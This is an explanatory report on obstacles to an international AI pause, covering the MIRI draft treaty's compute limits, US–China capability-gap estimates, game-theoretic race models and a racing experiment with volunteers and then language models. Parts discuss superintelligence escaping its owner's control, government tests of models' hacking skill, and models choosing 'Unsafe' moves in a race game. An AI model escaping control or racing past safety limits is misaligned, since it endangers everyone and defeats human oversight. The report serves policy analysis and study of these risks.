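# Geopolitical obstacles to an international AI pause: the US–China race and the position of middle powers

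## What a pause agreement would limit and who would have to join

A pause agreement would commit states to stop or cap the development of artificial intelligence (AI) above a stated level, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. No such agreement exists. Its advocates want it to cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, and many of them want it because they fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China lead the field and regard each other as rivals, so the usual objection is that if either stopped alone, it would hand the other whatever advantage the technology brings. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown, but according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to pursue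 one.

The other countries involved are middle powers, which in this debate means states that have no frontier AI developer but have markets, technology, territory or diplomatic weight that affect the states that do have one.

### Halt, cap and slowdown

People use "pause" for arrangements that require quite different things of governments. In a short halt, developers stop training above some level for a set period and then resume. Each country keeps its chips and engineers, so it gives up little as long as its rival stops too. Inspectors can concentrate on the biggest projects, because there is little time for anyone to find a way to get the same result with a smaller one.

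A cap on training computation with no end date becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of fixed size could achieve in two years what would take nine times as much computation today, and in a little over four years what would take a hundred times as much. States that want the cap to stay effective must therefore keep lowering it or restrict the research itself, which would require policing what scientists work on as well as how computers are used.

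In a coordinated slowdown, which the industry calls "pacing", companies keep developing AI but more slowly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives examples such as limiting the computing power that companies may use and limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. Holding a finished model back for months of safety tests does not count, since the developer's capabilities keep growing during the tests. A slowdown requires less sacrifice than a halt, but the parties have to agree on a speed, which is harder to define than a point at which to stop. If the United States and China slow by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. By contrast, Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own, much stricter plan.

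### The MIRI draft

That plan is a full draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published in November 2025. MIRI holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft has no official standing, but it gives specific numbers that show what a lasting cap would involve.

The main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and operations are easy to count. Under the draft, states would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to report the code, the data and the planned compute beforehand, and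 inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would cover further training of existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, many of them free to download, and no treaty could recall those, so people could go on using them.

The agreement would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility under monitoring. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Sixteen of these chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach the banned level. Anyone trying to reach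 that level with clusters below the chip limit would have to run one for at least that long or link many of them without being noticed.

How strict is 10^24? Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimated the training compute of many well-known models.

| Model | Country | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | United States | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
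| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | United States | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 500 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | United States | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 66 |
| Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | China | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 15 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4 |

The draft would require developers to train new models on a far smaller scale than the industry has used for years, rather than freeze training at today's level. GPT-4 was already at 21 times the limit in early 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a buffer against better algorithms. American companies would have to cut back more than Chinese ones, because their advantage lies in heavy use of computing power. The newest models are harder to compare with the limit, because Epoch AI's table ends in December 2025 and has no compute estimate even for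 the leading models of that autumn, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The draft would keep these limits in place until governments were satisfied that they could lift them, for example after years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That could take decades.

### Who would have to join

The draft gives power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council can take positive decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The head of that body can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Consensus protects each country from being outvoted, but the Council also approves challenge inspections (short-notice searches of suspected sites),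 so on a plain reading of the article either country could block a search of its own territory. The draft's remedy is for both countries to keep watch independently as well, using their own intelligence services.

Other states could sign, but they would start without a vote on the Council, which could invite some of them to its debates or admit them later. A companion text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same compute limits but a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need only a majority, so middle powers would have real votes, and Washington and Beijing could be outvoted. That is presumably why the later draft gives those two the whole council.

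An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next-closest developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They think most governments would follow the two powers, some because they are concerned about the risk and others to gain security guarantees or access to computing power, or to avoid sanctions.

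Some of those governments have leverage because AI chip production depends on a few companies in their countries. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, using lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Inspectors could track nearly every new advanced chip by monitoring these firms, but only if their home governments cooperated. Beijing claims Taiwan and would be very unlikely to accept it as a treaty party. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with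 the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How far China trails

Whether the United States could pause without China depends partly on the size of its lead. The usual measure is how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and is much less certain.

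Most backward-looking estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind US models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a newer figure of six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls (legal limits on selling chips and chip-making tools abroad).

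In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests in software, science, mathematics and hacking that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI took this as a sign that the gap was widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that independent measures showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's next test found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking with a model only four months older (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import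 AI 465*, 2026).

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in front-end coding tests run by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, compared with 20 for the American models. The two tests measured different skills, front-end coding and hacking, so neither settles how large the overall gap is.

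Two other figures in circulation do not measure China's lag in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the scores of the best American and Chinese models, which cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. Epoch AI also finds a four-month lag in 2026 between models that anyone can download and those that companies keep closed. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but this figure compares types of model rather than countries.

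Scher and colleagues conclude that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This equates how far Chinese models now trail American ones with how long they would take to catch up, which would be right if Chinese developers kept their present speed after the Americans stopped. ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt that they would. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies win back about half of that lead by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Without new American models to learn from, they would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American developers would shrink the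 lead but probably not eliminate it, and that Washington might regulate without any agreement with Beijing.

The evidence on distillation is limited, as ChinaTalk concedes, and the argument concerns a slowdown rather than a halt. If the United States stopped and China only slowed, China would eventually pull ahead on any of these estimates, so a lasting cap needs both countries. It is unclear how much of their lead Americans would give up for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

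### Four obstacles

The claims that China would never stop and that America would never stop can rest on four different grounds. The simplest is interest. A government may prefer the race because it doubts the danger or expects to win, and better inspections would not persuade it to join a deal it does not want. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt. In the conference version of their draft, published in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will does not exist (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

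A government may also want a mutual pause but refuse to sign because it expects the other side to cheat. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspections could reduce this distrust, but the same distrust can make a government reluctant to allow them, since inspectors looking for hidden chips may also see industrial and military secrets.

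By contrast, verification, or checking whether other parties comply, is largely a technical matter. The draft has to cover both large clusters of chips, which are expensive and draw a lot of power, and better algorithms, which may exist only in the heads of a few researchers.

Detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement, meaning the steps parties take to deter or stop violations. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a state that openly withdrew might resume training before sanctions had time to work. The draft permits cyber or military action as a last resort, but few governments would want to take such action against a nuclear power.

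One way to tell the obstacles apart is to imagine that the US and Chinese governments could each see every chip and training run on the other's territory. If both would then sign a pause agreement, the obstacle is verification, or distrust caused by poor verification. If one would still refuse, but would sign if it were sure that cheating would meet a forceful response, the obstacle is enforcement. If it would refuse even with that assurance, it does not want a pause.

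## What formal models of the race predict

If the United States were certain that China had stopped developing frontier AI, it might stop too, or it might continue in order to gain the benefits alone. China would face the same choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models these two preferences as different games, and a treaty that works in one may fail in the other.

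### Two games

In this model, the United States and China each choose once between holding back and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

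| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to race while the other holds back. If the other races, racing is still better than falling behind. Each therefore races whatever it expects of its rival, and both get a payoff of 1 when they could have had 2 by holding back. Inspections alone would not make a treaty hold, because proof that China had stopped would give the United States its best opportunity to race. The treaty would also need penalties large enough to cancel the gain from racing.

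The trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, swaps the two highest values, so a country would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone. The numbers here come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, because neither country wants to hold back alone. With these numbers, a country can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Good inspections can give both countries that confidence, and then neither has a reason to cheat.

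One preference separates the games: whether a country facing a rival that holds back would rather join it or race.

### Races that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the main models, gives no team the option of stopping. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

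A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. Setting µ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
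| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and a team's own shortcuts matter only if it wins. Information raises the risk because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead once everyone can see that the second team is close behind, whereas a team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether a shortcut would help.

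Both effects have exceptions. In the last row, full information is slightly safer than private information. Adding teams can also lower the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that some team always builds the AI, so their model can show how dangerous a race would be but not whether states could agree to avoid one. Applying it to the United States and China requires knowing how much speed each gains by giving up safety and how bad each thinks the other's success would be. The model also treats disaster as no worse than losing to the most hated rival, so it cannot represent a government that thinks extinction is worse than Chinese or American dominance.

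A decade later, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. Two states compete, and the one with the better performance is more likely to win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. At zero, each state has an equal chance, and as decisiveness grows, even a tiny lead settles the outcome. Greater decisiveness generally raises the risk, because giving up a little safety then improves a state's chance of winning by more.

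This addition changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut corners. In one worked case, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publicly known capabilities make the race safer than secret ones if decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous if it is above 6. When decisiveness is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Inspections that reveal how close a rival is could therefore make the race more dangerous if the agreement behind them collapsed and small leads were thought to be decisive.

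Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past races. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were slightly behind and hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. In the missile race of the same years, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' four. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. As the estimates narrowed, the work became secret and much faster.

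These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are a weak test of it. Each combination of gap and information has a single example, and nobody measured how much safety the countries gave up. The United States also entered the war while the estimates for the bomb were narrowing, and that alone was reason enough to hurry. Using the model to predict what AI developers will do would require evidence of how much a small technical lead raises a state's chance of winning.

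In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile and capable laggard may use it while still behind. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by the same group found that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk between moderate rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain for such cases, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for leading is high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

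### The argument for a trust dilemma

Restraint becomes possible once the dangers of racing can outweigh the benefits of winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that they do, using the premises of people who want the United States to build superintelligence first. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival above everything else.

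If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could overturn democracy at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would hold back if it expected the other to hold back too.

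Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will too, which supports their claim that verification need not be close to perfect. But the 11% depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which they chose to make the point. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5, the state would need to see a 67% chance.

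Another of their examples shows how fragile restraint is without an agreement. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, it will build. A treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10% to change that decision.

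The weakest premise is that states want only to survive. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that valued superiority for its own sake might race even if its rival had stopped, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Showing that their model fits the US–China race would require evidence that leaders in both countries see the technology as decisive, fear the race itself, and would give up a clear chance to win it.

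### RAND's dividing line

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Despite the paper's title, its model allows both games. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a careful or an accelerated pace, and exactly one reaches AGI first.

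The first country gets A and the second gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the inequality runs the other way. Take A as 10, B as 2 and x as 0.25. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, which is worth 25% of 8, or 2. If the shared cost is less than 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is more, each stays careful as long as it expects the other to.

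When one country accelerates, the other's best reply is always to accelerate too, however large c is. Both countries bear the full harm either way, so the second gains nothing by holding back. This result assumes that c is fixed. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, holding back could sometimes be the better reply.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries can sustain mutual care only if it earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it must earn them at least 1 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard even early on, since a developer that moves faster will often have better products to sell.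 Countries can also threaten to race forever after a violation, but this does little to deter a violator that would reach AGI before anyone could carry out the threat.

Determining which game the two countries are in would require measuring A, B, x and c as each government sees them. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments make the same estimates. In their model, each government chooses between two speeds, which is closer to the "pacing" that AI companies discuss than to a halt.

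A newer RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a more pessimistic result, that the United States and China would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

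### How costly a catastrophe must be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out how bad losing control of AI would have to be for self-interest to favour a pause. The May 2026 paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Each of two states either pauses or races. Four quantities determine the result. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The last, σ, stands for technological uncertainty, and a higher value makes the race less predictable. A state's expected payoff is

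P(it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(it loses) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the state's own safety level and r its rival's. Pausing means a safety level of 1. Racing means 0.85, or a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The first bracket covers victory, with its chance of success and its chance of disaster. The second covers defeat, when the rival's safety level decides whether the state loses safely or shares in the catastrophe.

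If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. If its rival pauses, it should pause too once C reaches

W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

where s is now the racing safety of 0.85 and p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival races, it should still pause once C reaches

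sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

Together, the thresholds produce four outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.2. B is then 0.75, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76, and the second is 5.67 × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.16. Below 0.76 both states race, between the two values the outcome depends on trust, and above 2.16 both pause. A state's payoffs at three values of C show the game changing:

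| | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

At 0.5, a state gains slightly more by racing against a paused rival than by pausing with it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.5, it no longer gains more by racing against a paused rival, but it would still race if it expected the rival to race. At 3, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

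If one state has a lead of 0.2, it wins 73% of the time when both make the same choice. It always pauses if the laggard pauses, because it is likely to win anyway. Below a C of about 0.70, both still race. Between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races, since the laggard has little hope of winning otherwise. Above 1.57, both pause. At a C of 1.8, these states would therefore both pause without the trust that equal states would need. With these settings, once the lead exceeds about 0.12, there is no range of C in which the outcome depends on trust.

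The thresholds depend heavily on uncertainty (σ). For equal states, lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the first threshold from 0.76 to 1.59 and the second from 2.16 to 8.86. Reducing the prize (W) to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.2 lowers them to 0.23 and 1.22.

### Problems with the model

In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race. If both states pause, one of them will develop superintelligence without any risk, and each has an even chance of being the one, so each gets a payoff of 0.50. If only one pauses while its rival races, it has a 32% chance of winning. Pausing in the model therefore means developing very carefully, whereas a pause agreement would stop development altogether.

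The results change if a halted state cannot win. A state that raced alone would then win unless disaster struck, for a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. If both governments value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, midway between victory and defeat, halting alongside a halted rival is better only if C exceeds about 2.33, three times the original threshold. If they value such a world no more than defeat, C must exceed 5.67. A state that halted while its rival raced would face the same 15% risk with no chance of winning, so it would always do better to race. Safe Harmony disappears, and as in RAND's model, a pause depends on each side believing that the other will keep to it.

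A second problem is that the safety level determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the danger falls from 15% to 1%, racing also becomes almost useless. The thresholds for equal states are then 1.44 and 1.54, so, judging by the formulas, a government's estimate of the danger hardly matters. But a government might think that racing brings the same speed at only a 1% risk. If B stays at 0.75, the first threshold rises to about 25, and disagreement over how dangerous the technology is could decide whether a country races.

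The 15% figure comes from surveys that asked researchers for their chances of very bad outcomes from AI. Those surveys do not measure how much danger racing adds. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. So σ measures how much luck affects which state gets there first, much like the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

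They assume the value of C too. To argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, they cite open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not whether Washington or Beijing would put C at 0.5 or at 5. The capability gap, Δ, is no easier to estimate, because there is no way to convert China's lag in months into a value for it.

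The model also has only two players and one move. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder, and they note that leaders compete for power at home, where elections can reward short-term choices. In the model, the losing state cannot go on to build its own superintelligence, although in practice a second developer could cause the same catastrophe later. A third country could do that even if the first two had stopped, so the model is of little use for predicting how long a pause would last.

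### Which game describes the race

The models disagree less than their titles suggest. Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues all find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from racing while others hold back outweighs the advantage of winning. They differ over whether it does, which depends on the facts and on what governments want.

The models' predictions depend heavily on how much the winner gains. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025), doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the winner gains less, so countries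 have less reason to race. They also have less reason to attack a rival's project, which weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's arguments for restraint.

Sabotage could also reduce the payoff from racing while the other side pauses, the incentive that makes a prisoner's dilemma so hard to escape. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would disable any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could make such a threat credible without using nuclear weapons.

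Governments will act on what they believe about all this, even if they are wrong. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. The two governments may also weigh the prize and the danger differently, so that one faces a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma. The government in the prisoner's dilemma would race whatever the other did, and the other, knowing this, would race too.

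## What experiments and policy games show

Formal models assume that each side works out its best move and makes it. To see how people actually behave, researchers have had volunteers play a simple version of the race, and policy institutes have asked experts to play governments and companies in longer games.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told each pair to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

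In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both played Safe, each got 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

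Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all of a player's points from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so losers kept their points from the rounds however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict who would play Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict who would play Unsafe.

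After seeing this, the researchers added the 10% group, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the group added later, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Why did raising the maximum from 60% to 90% change so little? The rules themselves suggest an answer. In a race of nine rounds, a player could expect these points:

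| Player's choices against rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

If players had to stick to one option throughout, the 60% and 90% versions would be trust dilemmas. But a half-step lead wins the whole prize, so a single Unsafe round beats a rival who always plays Safe. That round adds only about 7 percentage points of risk at the 60% maximum and 10 at the 90% maximum. Heavy penalties for constant recklessness therefore do little to discourage a small, well-timed violation. A pause agreement would have the same problem if a slight lead decided the race.

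### Playing Unsafe in reply

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people were more likely to play Unsafe just after their rival had done so. The odds slightly more than doubled, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. People who opened with Unsafe also played it somewhat more often later.

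The finding in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. The effect is statistically significant in a regression that includes each player's opening move (p = 0.048), but not in the same regression without it (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

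Even the estimated response to a rival depends on the statistical method. The preregistered type of regression allows each pair to have its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. In that regression, when a player had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of playing Unsafe next by 33%, compared with 84% in the main analysis, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory, and as associations rather than causal effects.

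The experiment is weak evidence of what states would do. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake and two minutes for each decision. They had no ministries to consult and no voters or generals to satisfy. They also started in equal positions, whereas the United States would enter any pause with a lead.

People who want a pause fear a disaster that would reach every country, including one that had held back. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and losing the race removed the risk altogether. If the volunteers had faced a shared danger, each would have had a reason to offer something in return for the other's restraint.

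They could not make such an offer, because the game gave them no way to negotiate or sign anything. The only way to punish a rival was to play Unsafe as well. They did have excellent information. After every round, each player saw the other's move, progress and accumulated risk, and inspectors of real AI projects could hardly expect to see as much. Still, more than half of the choices were Unsafe, which suggests that seeing what a rival does is not enough to produce restraint when there is no agreement. The experiment did not test whether good information would help two sides keep an agreement they had already made. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest commitments and coordinated slowdowns for later experiments.

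### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the game with AI language models in place of people. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this was not an independent replication. The team compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the volunteers over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
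|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

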